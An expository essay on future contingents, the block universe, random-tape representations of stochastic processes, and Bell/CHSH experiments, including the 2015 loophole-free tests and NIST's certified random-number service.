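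MacFarlane explains how the same prediction can lack a truth value when assessed on Tuesday and be true when assessed on Wednesday. He compares it to multiplayer rock, paper, scissors, in which the same "rock" beats one opponent and loses to another. He says that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it. If somebody proves on Tuesday that the toss is random, the speaker has to withdraw "it will land heads". If somebody offers the same proof on Wednesday, the speaker doesn't have to withdraw it, because they can point to the coin, which has landed heads.

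The hardest problem for Todd concerns probability. The statement that a fair coin will land heads seems as likely as not to be true, but on his view we already know that it is false. Todd responds by separating the chance of heads tomorrow, which is 1/2, from the chance that the statement "it will land heads" is true. In *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False* (2024), MacFarlane objects that this turns "will probably" into an idiom like "kick the bucket", whose meaning nobody could work out from its parts. In his replies to critics, published with the *Précis of The Open Future* (2024), Todd calls this "a terrible problem" and does not claim to have solved it. He argues that MacFarlane has a similar problem, since it is strange to be 90 per cent confident of something one takes to be neither true nor false. This reply seems fair, and it favours the thin red line, on which a prediction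 is already either true or false, so one can be half sure of it in the ordinary way.

### Objections to the thin red line

Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green named the thin red line in a 1994 paper that argued against it. One of their objections, which MacFarlane shares, is that marking one history as actual abandons real indeterminism. If God looked at the tree on Tuesday and saw the line run to heads, tails would be "possible" only in the sense that people who couldn't see the line didn't know it was ruled out.

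If events were replayed from Tuesday's state and the red line were part of that state, the replay would have to end in heads and the coin wouldn't be random. But for an Ockhamist the line is a soft fact. It runs to heads on Tuesday *because* the coin lands heads on Wednesday, so it doesn't carry over to the replay, which may end in tails. The laws and the hard facts still give each result a probability of 1/2. The objection therefore fails against the Ockhamist, although it would succeed against someone who thought the line guided events.

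Belnap and Green also raised a more technical objection about moments that never come about. People say things like, "The coin will land heads. But it could land tails, and in that case it will land tails again later, although it could land heads then." The second "will" is about the future of a moment outside the actual history. A single red line never reaches that moment, so every moment in the tree seems to need its own line.

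Belnap and Green proposed two conditions for such lines. Every moment must lie on its own line, and if one moment is earlier than another, both must have the same line. Together these conditions rule out a branching tree, because every possible later moment would have to lie on the earlier moment's line. The obvious repair is to require the same line only when the later moment lies on the earlier one's line. Belnap later accepted this as a plausible alternative.

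But this repair creates a new problem. Suppose Tuesday's line runs to heads, and consider the moment on Wednesday at which the coin lands tails instead. At that moment the coin has landed tails, yet it is false that on Tuesday it was going to land tails, because Tuesday's line runs to heads. The solution is to leave the line out of the meaning of "will". We first work out whether the whole sentence is true on each history, as Prior did, and then check whether it is true on the line of the moment at which someone says it. From the tails moment, we go back to Tuesday and forward again along the same history, so we correctly arrive at tails. MacFarlane, who rejects the thin red line on other grounds, concedes that Belnap and Green's technical arguments don't apply to this version. Malpass and Wawer instead keep one fixed line for the whole tree and combine it with supervaluationism.

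Todd objects on metaphysical grounds. He asks what makes it true on Tuesday that the coin will land heads if both outcomes are still open. He thinks defenders of the line must accept brute facts about the future that rest on nothing in the present or past, and he would rather not accept them.

### Retro-closure and the all-knowing being

*Retro-closure* is the principle that whatever happens was always going to happen. In Prior's notation, it is p → *P*(*n*)*F*(*n*)p for any number of days *n*. Thomason thought it a matter of logic that if there is space travel, then it was true that there would be space travel. People also seem to assume the principle when they tell a successful forecaster "You were right".

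De Florio and Frigerio add an example from the linguist Andrea Bonomi. Leo is driving round the Dijon ring road and hasn't decided whether to spend the night in Besançon, Metz or Paris. A police camera photographs him, and he then chooses Besançon. If asked the next day what Leo was doing in the photograph, one might well answer that he was going to Besançon, though nobody could truly have said so at the time. This is less convincing than the forecaster example, since someone who knew the whole story might prefer to say that he was still making up his mind.

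Thin red line theorists can easily accept retro-closure, and Peirceans reject it. Supervaluationists and relativists want to combine it with an open future, in which no future contingent is true beforehand. Todd and Rabern (2021) argue in *Future Contingents and the Logic of Temporal Omniscience* that this combination is untenable. They test it by asking whether it allows for an all-knowing being who lives in time. They don't assume that such a being exists, only that a theory of what "will" means should not rule one out.

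Suppose first that the being believes something if and only if it is so. On Tuesday we ask whether it expects heads and whether it expects tails, and it says no to both. On Wednesday the coin lands heads, and we ask whether it had expected that. By retro-closure, on Tuesday the coin was going to land heads, so the being must have believed this then, and it answers yes. But this seems to require a change in its state of mind on Tuesday. A prediction can turn out to have been correct because its correctness depends on a later event, but whether someone held a belief on Tuesday should not depend on what happens on Wednesday.

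Todd and Rabern illustrate the difficulty by supposing that the being acts on its beliefs. If it expects a sea battle next year, it will employ a thousand workers from Tyre to build a stone wall round the city. If it expects peace, it will employ a thousand from Sidon to build a temple from the same stones. If its present belief depends on next year's events, so does the present position of the stones, and it is unclear what the city looks like now.

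One can avoid this by saying that the being believes only what is *settled*, meaning true on every open history. On Tuesday it then expects neither result, and it misses nothing, because neither is settled. But on Wednesday, retro-closure implies that the coin had been going to land heads, which the being didn't expect. So on Tuesday the being can correctly call itself all-knowing while foreseeing that on Wednesday it will have to admit that it wasn't all-knowing on Tuesday.

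In his 2024 reply, MacFarlane says that Todd and Rabern are wrong about what the being should say. If asked on Tuesday whether it expects heads, it should say nothing, because what it believes is itself unsettled. He sees nothing incoherent in a belief that later events settle. Someone who can't accept this can weaken the definition of omniscience, much as Aquinas limited God's omnipotence to what is possible. He also points out that the clash depends on the future really being open, which is a claim about the world, so the meaning of "will" does not by itself rule out an all-knowing being.

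Todd answered with a thought experiment in *Future Contingents, Openness, and the Possibility of Omniscience* (2025). We toss a random coin 10,000 times, and after every toss a being truthfully says that it had expected that result. But when we ask it to write down the next result so that we can lock the paper away, it can't. Its perfect record consists entirely of beliefs that it could never have reported before the toss.

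Probabilities make the problem worse. If peace tomorrow has a probability of 0.1, a rational being that knows this will be only 10 per cent confident of peace. If peace comes anyway, retro-closure implies that the being believed all along that it would come, while being 90 per cent confident that it wouldn't. These arguments seem decisive against the silent being.

Todd also shows that the problem of settled belief arises even without a god. Suppose Jones has no opinion on whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Smith agrees that this isn't ignorance, because there is no truth for Jones to know. The next day there is a battle, and Smith says it was true yesterday that there would be one, so Jones was ignorant after all. Jones can fairly protest that Smith is rewriting history. Todd concludes that anyone who wants an open future should deny retro-closure, and that those who want to keep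 retro-closure should accept a thin red line.

Todd leaves the task of keeping both for future work, but De Florio and Frigerio had already offered a way to do it. They judge every statement at one time and from a "now" that may be a different time. "It will land heads" is not true at Tuesday when judged from Tuesday, but it is true at Tuesday when judged from Wednesday, because the passage of time has eliminated the histories in which the coin lands tails. A believer, however, represents the world from the time at which the belief occurs, so to describe what someone believed on Tuesday we must move the "now" back to Tuesday. Judged from there, the all-knowing being missed no truth about the coin, and at every moment it believes exactly what is true from that moment. De Florio and Frigerio admit that their whole solution depends on this rule about belief, which they assume rather than derive.

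Their system is consistent, and it answers Smith: the truth that he accuses Jones of missing exists only from Wednesday's standpoint. But it makes retro-closure a much weaker claim than it first appears. Todd asks why we would say "it was true yesterday" if nobody who failed to believe it was ignorant. One possible answer is that saying so credits the forecasters who were right and tells us who won the bet. It does not describe anything that existed on Tuesday. On this account, "the coin was always going to land heads" becomes true when the coin lands, and it says little more than that the coin landed heads. Someone who means that there was already a truth about the coin on Tuesday needs the thin red line, or a picture of time on which Wednesday already existed.

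### The block universe

According to the *block universe* view, past, present and future events are all equally real. Time is a dimension along which events have positions, as places have positions in space. "Now" refers to the speaker's position in time, just as "here" refers to the speaker's position in space. On this view, dinosaurs and next week's coin tosses are as real as anything happening today.

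Much of the support for this view comes from Einstein's special relativity, in which observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now. Suppose two people walk past each other at one metre per second, one towards the Andromeda galaxy and the other away from it. The events in Andromeda that are simultaneous with their meeting for one walker are about six days apart from those that are simultaneous with it for the other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that this rules out any division between real present events and unreal future ones. Howard Stein replied the next year that, for a given place and time, one can still treat as settled only those events from which a signal could already have arrived. Relativity therefore supports the block view but doesn't require it.

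In a block universe, "It will land heads" is true on Tuesday because the coin lands heads on Wednesday, and Wednesday's toss exists, just not on Tuesday. Todd's argument for an open future starts from presentism, the claim that only the present exists, which believers in a block universe reject.

A block universe can be indeterministic, though people often assume otherwise because everything in it is "already there". Determinism is about how the parts of the block are related, specifically whether Tuesday's state and the laws together entail what happens on Wednesday. If a coin lands heads truly at random, the laws also allow a block that is identical up to the toss but has tails after it, so determinism is false. If we draw the coin counter's path 0, 1, 0, 1 on graph paper, the whole path is on the page, but the second step still had a probability of 1/2 given the first. Almost everyone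 accepts that an atom's random decay last year is now fixed and fully real, without concluding that it was necessary. Believers in the block universe take the same view of next year's decays.

The block doesn't make actions pointless either. Chrysippus's reply to the Idle Argument still holds, since a patient's recovery can be in the block because someone called the doctor. Nobody can change the past, present or future in the sense of making Friday go one way and then another, but nobody needs to do that to affect what happens.

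Critics say that this leaves too little of openness. MacFarlane's 2003 paper makes the point against the philosopher David Lewis, who held that each possible world has a single history. For Lewis, to say that the coin could land tails is to say that in another world, which matches ours until the toss, a duplicate of the coin lands tails. MacFarlane objects that only one future then contains this very coin toss, so the future is in that sense determined. Todd has a similar complaint about any view on which the facts about the future are already "there", like the text of a book that nobody has read yet. (A block can also branch, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Lewis complained that if the future holds both a sea fight and no sea fight, it makes no sense to wonder which it will be.)

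MacFarlane's objection uses "determined" in an unusual sense. Only one future contains the toss, but nothing before the toss, even combined with the laws, entails which future that is. A defender of the block can say that randomness implies no more openness than this. A critic may want the stronger openness of a future that does not yet exist. Randomness can't provide that, since a block may contain any number of random events. Determinism doesn't rule it out either. In a deterministic world where only the present existed, Wednesday's toss would not be real on Tuesday, but its result would already be fixed.

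## Writing the random numbers down in advance

Some people argue that true randomness changes nothing because anyone could have generated the random numbers before the process began. If the coin counter takes its steps from a finished list of numbers instead of a coin, its whole run is fixed in advance, yet it moves exactly as it would if each number were generated when needed. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen relied on this idea in an argument about quantum particles. The idea doesn't depend on a theory of time or on what "will" means.

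### The random tape

A *random tape* is a list of random numbers, imagined as written before the process starts and read off step by step. With a tape, every step of a random model takes the form

next state = *f*(current state, next number on the tape),

where *f* is an ordinary function. Let the numbers lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For the coin counter, *f* adds 1 if the number is below 0.5 and subtracts 1 otherwise. If the tape reads 0.31, 0.72, 0.08, the counter goes up to +1, down to 0 and up again to +1. Any rerun with the same tape also ends at +1.

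The same method works for other probabilities. If a state has three possible successors with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, numbers below 0.2 lead to the first, numbers from 0.2 up to 0.7 lead to the second, and the rest lead to the third. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) contains a proof that every table of transition probabilities can be reproduced with a random tape whose entries are functions, each giving a successor for every state. *Representation of Markov chains by random maps* (2012) cites a theorem by Yuri Kifer that covers far more general spaces of states, including continuous ones.

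The model is strictly deterministic only if its state includes the unread part of the tape. The counter then starts in the state (0; 0.31, 0.72, 0.08, …), and the only possible next state is (1; 0.72, 0.08, …). Werndl describes a cruder construction that works for every random process. Each state is a complete history, past and future, with a pointer at the present moment. The law moves the pointer forward one place, and an observer sees only the entry under it. Werndl calls this "a cheat" because the states already contain the outcomes the model is supposed to produce.

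The argument that randomness changes nothing then runs as follows:

1. One can rewrite any random process as a function and a tape.
2. The rewritten process gives every history the same probability as the original did.
3. In the rewritten process, the starting state determines the outcome.
4. So the outcome of the original process was as good as determined from the start.

The first three claims are correct and stronger than they may seem, because some quite natural deterministic systems already contain a tape.

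### The doubling map

The *doubling map* takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole part, and repeats with the result. It is easiest to follow in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling a number moves each digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has crossed the point.

The number 0.6875 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16, which is 0.1011 in binary. If an observer writes down 1 whenever the current number is at least one half and 0 whenever it is smaller, the map reads out the digits of its own starting point:

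| Current number | In binary | Observer writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 | 0.1011 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

After that the number is 0 and stays there, because 0.6875 has only four binary digits. But almost every number between 0 and 1 has binary digits that go on for ever without repeating. Nolland (2025) uses the map in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* to show how a deterministic rule can behave exactly like a fair coin. If every starting point is equally likely, the observer's record has the same probabilities as a series of independent tosses. For example, the starting points that begin 0.1011 fill an interval of length 1/16, which is also the probability of getting any particular sequence from four tosses.

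The doubling map can also supply the numbers for the coin counter. Starting at 0.31, it produces 0.31, 0.62 and 0.24, so the counter again goes up, down and up. The first number on the earlier tape is therefore enough to determine all three moves.

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger devised a very similar device for photons. In 1943 the mathematician Edmund Whittaker had argued that no hidden property of a photon could determine whether it passes through a polariser, a filter that sorts light by its direction of polarisation. If the polariser is at an angle φ to the light's polarisation, a fraction cos²φ of the photons pass. If each photon carried a simple "pass" or "don't pass", Whittaker reasoned, the fraction that passed would be fixed while the photons were in flight, yet an experimenter can still change that fraction by turning the polariser.

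Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*, transcribes the reply that Schrödinger drafted but never published. Schrödinger gave each photon a number *x* between 0 and 1, with all values equally common. A photon passes if *x* is at least sin²φ, which gives the right fraction at every angle. Its number then changes to (*x* − sin²φ)/cos²φ if it passed, or to *x*/sin²φ if it was reflected, so that the numbers in each beam are evenly spread again for the next polariser. At 45 degrees, sin²φ and cos²φ are both 1/2, and the two rules become 2*x* − 1 and 2*x*. That is the doubling map. (Bell's theorem later put severe limits on models of this sort for pairs of particles, but for single photons Schrödinger's works.)

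### Telling the two kinds of model apart

Mathematicians long assumed that no deterministic system from real science could behave as randomly as a coin. Werndl's handbook article *Determinism and Indeterminism* describes how Andrei Kolmogorov, who founded modern probability theory, hoped to separate the two kinds of model by their entropy, a measure of how much new information a process produces at each step. This didn't work, because a fair coin produces one bit per toss and many Newtonian systems turned out to produce a positive amount too. From the 1960s on, mathematicians proved that the possible histories of several such systems match those of a repeatedly thrown die, one to one and with the same probabilities. These systems include some billiard tables with rounded obstacles, like the one in Hoefer's example of chaos.

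Better instruments would not necessarily reveal the difference. Suppose an instrument shows the first three binary digits of the current number in the doubling map, and it now reads 101. The next reading must be 010 or 011, because the last two digits move one place to the left and a new digit appears after them. Successive readings are no longer independent, as coin tosses are, but they still fit a random model in which each reading has two possible successors, each with probability 1/2. An instrument that shows a hundred digits lets the observer predict the next 99 left-or-right positions, but it gives no information about the one after that.

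Werndl proves general versions of both points. Under mild conditions, no process with independent steps can match a deterministic system at every level of precision. But at any precision short of perfect, every system of the die-throwing kind has a matching *Markov process*, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl 2011) extends such results to systems that change continuously. Nobody can therefore tell which kind of model is true from the probabilities of the observations alone.

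There may still be good reasons to prefer one model. Ever finer measurements would favour the deterministic model if they kept revealing new states, and the random model if they eventually stopped doing so. Nobody can keep measuring forever, so Werndl (2011), in *On Choosing Between Deterministic and Indeterministic Models*, uses indirect evidence instead. Observations of the planets support Galileo's law of falling bodies because Newton's theory connects the two. In the same way, a Newtonian model of a gas gains support from the success of other Newtonian models, while a random model built only to copy the Newtonian model's predictions does not. But if the best fundamental theory is a random one, the same reasoning can favour the random model.

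Appeals to simplicity seem weaker. *Does Chance Hide Necessity?* (2014) defends determinism on the ground that scientists have already traced many probabilities back to deterministic processes, such as fluid flow and pseudo-random generators, so the rest might be traceable too. A world with only deterministic events would also be the simplest. Schrödinger shared the wish for unity but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the familiar laws of nature had turned out to be statistical, that people imagined exact laws underneath them out of habit, and that dropping the exact laws would give a more unified picture of the world. He also thought that experiment and logic together "can never prove" that either view is impossible, and Del Santo takes the photon model as a demonstration of this by someone who favoured indeterminism.

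Nolland suggests that the distinction between determinism and indeterminism may exist only in our models, not in the world. The mathematical results don't imply this, because two models that match on every observation can still differ on what would happen if events were replayed.

### Does the tape exist?

The fourth step of the argument assumes that if the rewritten process is deterministic, the original is too. If matching probabilities were enough to show this, the same reasoning would show that Hoefer's billiard ball is truly random, because a random process matches every observation of the ball that real instruments can make.

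If the tape is a real part of the starting state, such as a printed table of random digits that somebody feeds into the counter, then it determines the outcome, and a replay from any moment after the printing would repeat it. But the process that reads the table isn't truly random. If the printers got their digits by tossing a truly random coin, the randomness just occurred earlier, in the tosses, and the outcome was still open before them.

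Aaronson (2013) remarks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, gets its determinism by "pushing all the randomness back to the beginning of time". Moving the randomness does change when each event was determined. But as Nolland points out, neither a deterministic model nor a random one explains why this history occurred and not another with the same probability. The deterministic model puts the unexplained part into the starting point, and the random model spreads it over the steps. For example, learning that the starting number was 0.31 does little to explain why the counter went up, down and up.

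Alternatively, the tape might only list how the tosses come out. Every history has such a list, whether or not anything determined the outcomes. On this reading, the list is a soft fact, like the Ockhamist's thin red line, and a replay need not match it. So "the numbers were already written down" adds nothing to the claim that it was true in advance how the tosses would come out. The argument is persuasive only because it shifts from treating the tape as a mere list to treating it as something that controls the process.

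### What would have happened otherwise

A tape also settles questions that the random process left open. Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and a lamp. Each button lights the lamp half the time, and after one press the machine moves on to the next number. Somebody presses A and the lamp stays dark. One question the random process leaves open is whether the lamp would have come on if they had pressed B.

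Suppose first that the lamp lights whenever the number is below 0.5, whichever button the person presses. If the number was 0.72, B would have failed too. Suppose instead that A lights the lamp when the number is below 0.5 and B lights it when the number is 0.5 or more. With 0.72 on the tape, A fails as before, but B would have worked. A third version of the machine uses a separate number for each button, so A's failure is no evidence about whether B would have worked.

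| How the machine uses the tape | A works | B works | After A fails, probability that B would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both buttons | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Opposite rules | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A separate number for each button | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No series of presses can show which version is correct, because a person can press only one button on each occasion. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) contains essentially this example. Infinitely many versions lie in between, as *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) makes explicit for yes-or-no models in general. Let λ be the fraction of occasions on which the lamp would stay dark whichever button somebody pressed. For this machine, the probability that the other button would have changed the result is 1 − 2λ, which can be anything from 0 to 1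 because λ can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

In general, different random choices among functions can give the same transition probabilities. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), even knowing what causes what, and the probability of every result under every intervention, generally isn't enough to answer questions like "What would B have done?" without further assumptions about the functions. So step 1 of the tape argument changes more than the notation. Whoever rewrites the process has to pick one of infinitely many answers to that question, and the original process gives no reason to pick any of them.

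These answers can matter to a doctor whose patient didn't recover on one drug and who may want to know whether the other would have worked. If hidden differences between patients settle who recovers, the question has a definite answer, even if nobody can find it. If recovery is truly random, perhaps the most anyone can correctly say is that the other drug would have had a 50 per cent chance of working. People can reason about causes without choosing a tape. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) describes how to extend standard causal models to indeterministic laws by replacing each function with a relation, which allows the same cause to have several possible effects.

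A defender of the tape can consistently claim that one of these versions is the real one, although nobody will ever know which. But that claim is a hypothesis about the world, and the fact that one can always rewrite a random process does not support it.

### God's Encyclopedia

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that this kind of determinism is too easy to claim. A religious person might say that God's Encyclopedia, which only God can read, lists everything that will ever happen. A secular person might define "the present state of the universe" to include whatever is needed to determine the future, even if no measurement could reveal it. If physics seems to leave an event open, this person adds another hidden variable. No discovery could refute either claim. Aaronson concludes that a determinism which holds in every logically possible universe has no "fangs" and can't threaten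 any free will worth talking about.

Determinism becomes a substantial claim when its defenders add restrictions, for example that the hidden variables are simple or that influences don't travel faster than light. Requiring simplicity makes a large difference. The Mersenne Twister produces its enormous run of numbers from an internal state of about 20,000 bits and a short program. A tape of a million truly random tosses almost never has such a short description. In any given language, fewer than one such tape in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the tape, because there are too few short descriptions. Laplace's intelligence was supposed to work out the future from one state and a few laws, but with the Encyclopedia it would only have to look the future up.

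Aaronson's objection is decisive against inferring that the world is determined from the fact that it can be described that way. It doesn't show that no tape exists. We can't test for such a tape, which is a reason not to believe in it, but if it really settled what everyone does, it would be as alarming as the strings on Hoefer's marionette.

### Digits that do not exist yet

The doubling map is deterministic, but its starting point resembles the Encyclopedia. A typical starting point has infinitely many digits with no pattern, and those digits list the whole future. The physicist Nicolas Gisin doubts that any physical quantity has such digits. In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018), he argues that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so a particle's position can't have infinitely many patternless digits. Mathematicians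 call numbers with such digits "real" numbers, along with ordinary ones like 1/2, but Gisin thinks "random numbers" would be a better name. In *Time Really Passes, Science Can't Deny That* (2016), he had already asked whether anyone would have believed that such numbers were the basis of determinism if schools had taught them under that name.

Gisin and Flavio Del Santo developed an alternative in *Physics without Determinism* (2019). As *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) explains, they replace each exact quantity with a sequence of *propensities*, one for each binary digit. A propensity is the digit's objective tendency to be 1. The first few digits are settled, so their propensities are 0 or 1. Digits far enough along have a propensity of 1/2, and they become definite only as time passes.

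Suppose the doubling map's starting point is 0.1011 followed by digits that don't yet have values. The map reads out 1, 0, 1, 1 as before, but the fifth result and every later one are now truly random. The rule is still "double and drop the whole part". The only change is that each of these later digits gets its value as the map uses it. Gisin says in *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) that these fresh random bits are equivalent in practice to the randomness hidden in the starting point in the usual theory. Even Newtonian physics could then be indeterministic without any change in its predictions.

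Gisin also fairly points out that most physicists are inconsistent. They are willing to add exact values to classical physics, though no one can measure them, but are reluctant to add hidden variables to quantum mechanics.

*Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* (2020) introduces into the debate a distinction between a thing and its representation, and one reply relies on it. The diagonal of a square with sides one metre long measures √2 metres, and the digits of √2 never end or repeat. If we take the diagonal as the unit of length, it measures exactly 1. So the endless digits may come from how we write the length down, not from the length itself. This example isn't quite fair to Gisin, who allows for numbers like √2 because a short program can generate all their digits. But the reply can be made more general. A particle can be at an exact point without storing a description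 of that point the way a book stores text. The limit on information may apply only to what somebody could record in a region and recover from it.

The other difficulty is that the two theories make the same predictions. Gisin and Del Santo's version shows that the success of Newtonian physics never proved that the later digits exist, but it doesn't rule them out. Its defenders also still have to explain exactly when a digit becomes definite. In one version of the doubling map, the whole tape exists at the start, and in the other, its digits come into existence one at a time. Both versions use the same function *f*, so we can't tell from the mathematics of the tape which one describes the world.

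## What quantum experiments say about outcomes fixed in advance

Anyone can rewrite a single random process as a function and a tape. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that this is not always possible for two processes that are far apart and can't affect each other. Quantum mechanics predicts that measurements on certain pairs of particles will be more strongly correlated than any tape carried by the pair would allow, and experiments have since confirmed this. These experiments restrict how outcomes could have been fixed in advance, but they don't prove that the world is random.

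### The CHSH game

The simplest version of Bell's argument is the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Alice and Bob know the rules and can plan together beforehand, but during the game they sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. A referee sends Alice a random bit *x* and Bob a random bit *y*, each 0 or 1. Alice answers with a bit *a* and Bob with a bit *b*. They win if *a* + *b* = *xy* (mod 2), which means that their answers must differ if *x* and *y* are both 1 and match otherwise.

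Suppose they prepare every answer in advance. Their plan then consists of four bits: Alice's answers *a*₀ and *a*₁ to the questions 0 and 1, and Bob's answers *b*₀ and *b*₁. To win every time, they would need all of the following:

| Alice's question | Bob's question | Needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | *a*₀ + *b*₀ is even |
| 0 | 1 | *a*₀ + *b*₁ is even |
| 1 | 0 | *a*₁ + *b*₀ is even |
| 1 | 1 | *a*₁ + *b*₁ is odd |

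If we add up the four sums, each bit appears twice, so the total is even. But winning in all four cases would require three even sums and one odd sum, which add up to an odd number, so no plan can do it. The best plans, such as always answering 0, win in three cases, or 75 per cent of the time.

A shared random tape doesn't help. Each entry can only tell the players which prepared plan to use in that round, so the tape gives them a mixture of plans, as Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) point out in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*. Each plan wins at most 75 per cent of the time, so a mixture can't do better. Private coins don't help either, because each player could toss them before the game and write down the results without changing the chance of winning.

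The players can do better with *entangled* photons, which quantum mechanics describes as a pair without giving a complete description of each one separately. If Alice and Bob measure the polarisation of their photons at angles that differ by θ, they get the same result with probability cos²θ. In the strategy that Cleve and colleagues describe, Alice uses an angle of 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, while Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°:

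| Questions | Difference between the angles | Answers must be | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 22.5° | the same | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 0 and 1 | 22.5° | the same | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 1 and 0 | 22.5° | the same | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 1 and 1 | 67.5° | different | 1 − cos² 67.5° ≈ 0.854 |

Alice and Bob win about 85 per cent of the time, and Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better. But neither player can use the photons to send a message. Bob answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time whatever question Alice gets, and the correlation appears only when they compare their questions and answers.

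Entangled players keep their advantage when the referee hands out the questions for *n* rounds together and the players have to win every round. *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) settles how well players without entanglement can do in this version. By planning so that their losses tend to fall together, they can raise their chance of winning every round above 0.75 to the power *n*, but the paper proves that they can't beat about 0.809 to the power *n*. Players with entangled particles can reach 0.854 to the power *n*, which makes them over 200 times as likely to win all the rounds when there are 100.

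### Fine's theorem

In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that, for experiments like this one, three conditions always hold or fail together:

- The results stay within the 75 per cent limit, both in this game and in the versions of it that come from relabelling the questions and answers.
- A *local* model reproduces the results, meaning one in which each side's answer depends only on its own question and on what the two sides share from the past. The model may be random or deterministic.
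- A single table of probabilities for all four answers, *a*₀, *a*₁, *b*₀ and *b*₁, gives the right probabilities for every pair of answers that anyone can observe together.

The table in the last condition would describe what each player would have answered to the question the referee didn't ask. There were infinitely many ways to fill in what the lamp's other button would have done, but there is no way to fill in the missing answers for the quantum results if Alice's answers can't depend on which question Bob gets, and Bob's can't depend on which question Alice gets.

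Fine's theorem also explains why local randomness can't account for any results that local determinism can't. Cator and Landsman (2014), in *Constraints on determinism*, show that any local random model can be made deterministic, with the same probabilities, by giving each side its own list of random numbers, so that the outcome of every possible measurement is fixed in advance.

Bell's result doesn't favour chance over determinism. A theory in which each particle independently produces a random outcome fails the test just as badly as one in which each particle carries its own predetermined outcomes.

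### The tests of 2015

Physicists usually report the results of these experiments as a number called *S*, where the probability of winning is 1/2 + *S*/8. With prepared answers, *S* can't exceed 2, which corresponds to winning 75 per cent of the time, while quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

Experimenters began testing Bell's prediction in the 1970s, but for decades every test left some loophole. For example, if a signal can travel between the rooms in time, Bob's answer can depend on Alice's question, so the rooms have to be far apart and the measurements fast.

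Lost particles create another loophole. If the players may leave questions unanswered and the referee throws those rounds away, each entry on their tape can contain a guess at Alice's next question. Alice answers 0 if the guess is right and otherwise stays silent. Whenever she answers, Bob knows her question, so they win every round that counts. To exclude this, experimenters have to detect most of the particles. Photon tests like those described below have to detect at least two thirds.

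The players could also win every round if their tape listed the referee's questions. In a laboratory, the questions are the settings of the measuring devices, so the choice of settings has to be independent of the particles. Physicists call a failure of this condition the freedom-of-choice loophole.

Three groups addressed all of these problems together in 2015. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports the Delft experiment, which used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Each side chose a setting and finished its measurement within the 4.27 millionths of a second that light takes to cover that distance. The group played 245 rounds in 220 hours and won 196 of them, or 80 per cent, whereas prepared answers would win at most about 184 on average. *S* was 2.42. The probability of a local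 model doing at least this well by luck is at most 0.039, so the result is fairly weak evidence by the standards of physics.

The photon experiments gave much stronger evidence because they could run far more trials. *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment under the Hofburg palace in Vienna, with detectors 58 metres apart and a laser that fired a million pulses a second for just under an hour. The group used a related inequality that counts "no photon" as an answer, so they didn't have to discard any trials. The probability of their result under a local model was at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹. They rightly note that with a probability this small, an error in the apparatus is a bigger worry than chance. *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues, 2015) reports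 an experiment in Boulder, Colorado, where the corresponding probability was 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ after allowing for possible slight predictability in the settings.

No experiment can close the freedom-of-choice loophole completely. The devices that choose the settings share a distant past with the particles, and something in that past might have influenced both. Hensen and colleagues could exclude only theories in which the settings were determined no more than 690 billionths of a second before the devices recorded them. *Testing Local Realism into the Past without Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2018) describes an experiment that used light from stars on opposite sides of the sky to choose the settings, so a common cause would have had to act at least 11 years before the experiment.

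All of these tests also assume that a result is final once a device has recorded it. Together they make it very hard to believe that the particles carried predetermined results that were independent of the choice of settings and that nothing far away could affect. Anyone who thinks outcomes are fixed in advance has to reject at least one part of that description.

### Certified random numbers

The same kind of experiment now supplies random numbers to the public. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that the US standards agency NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder run. *Nature* published the results in June 2025. For each request, a NIST laboratory sends entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart and completes 15 million trials in a minute. Computers at the university work out how unpredictable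 the results must have been and condense them into 512 bits. In its first 40 days, the service succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and software errors caused most of the failures.

The raw results are far from evenly random. To publish 512 bits, the team needs at least 820 bits of *min-entropy*, meaning that nobody could guess the whole raw record with better odds than about 1 in 2⁸²⁰. The photons take about 11 seconds on average to supply this, or about 3,300 trials for each bit of min-entropy. An independent service then provides a random seed for condensing the raw results. The university publicly commits to the data before anyone can know the seed, so no single party controls the output.

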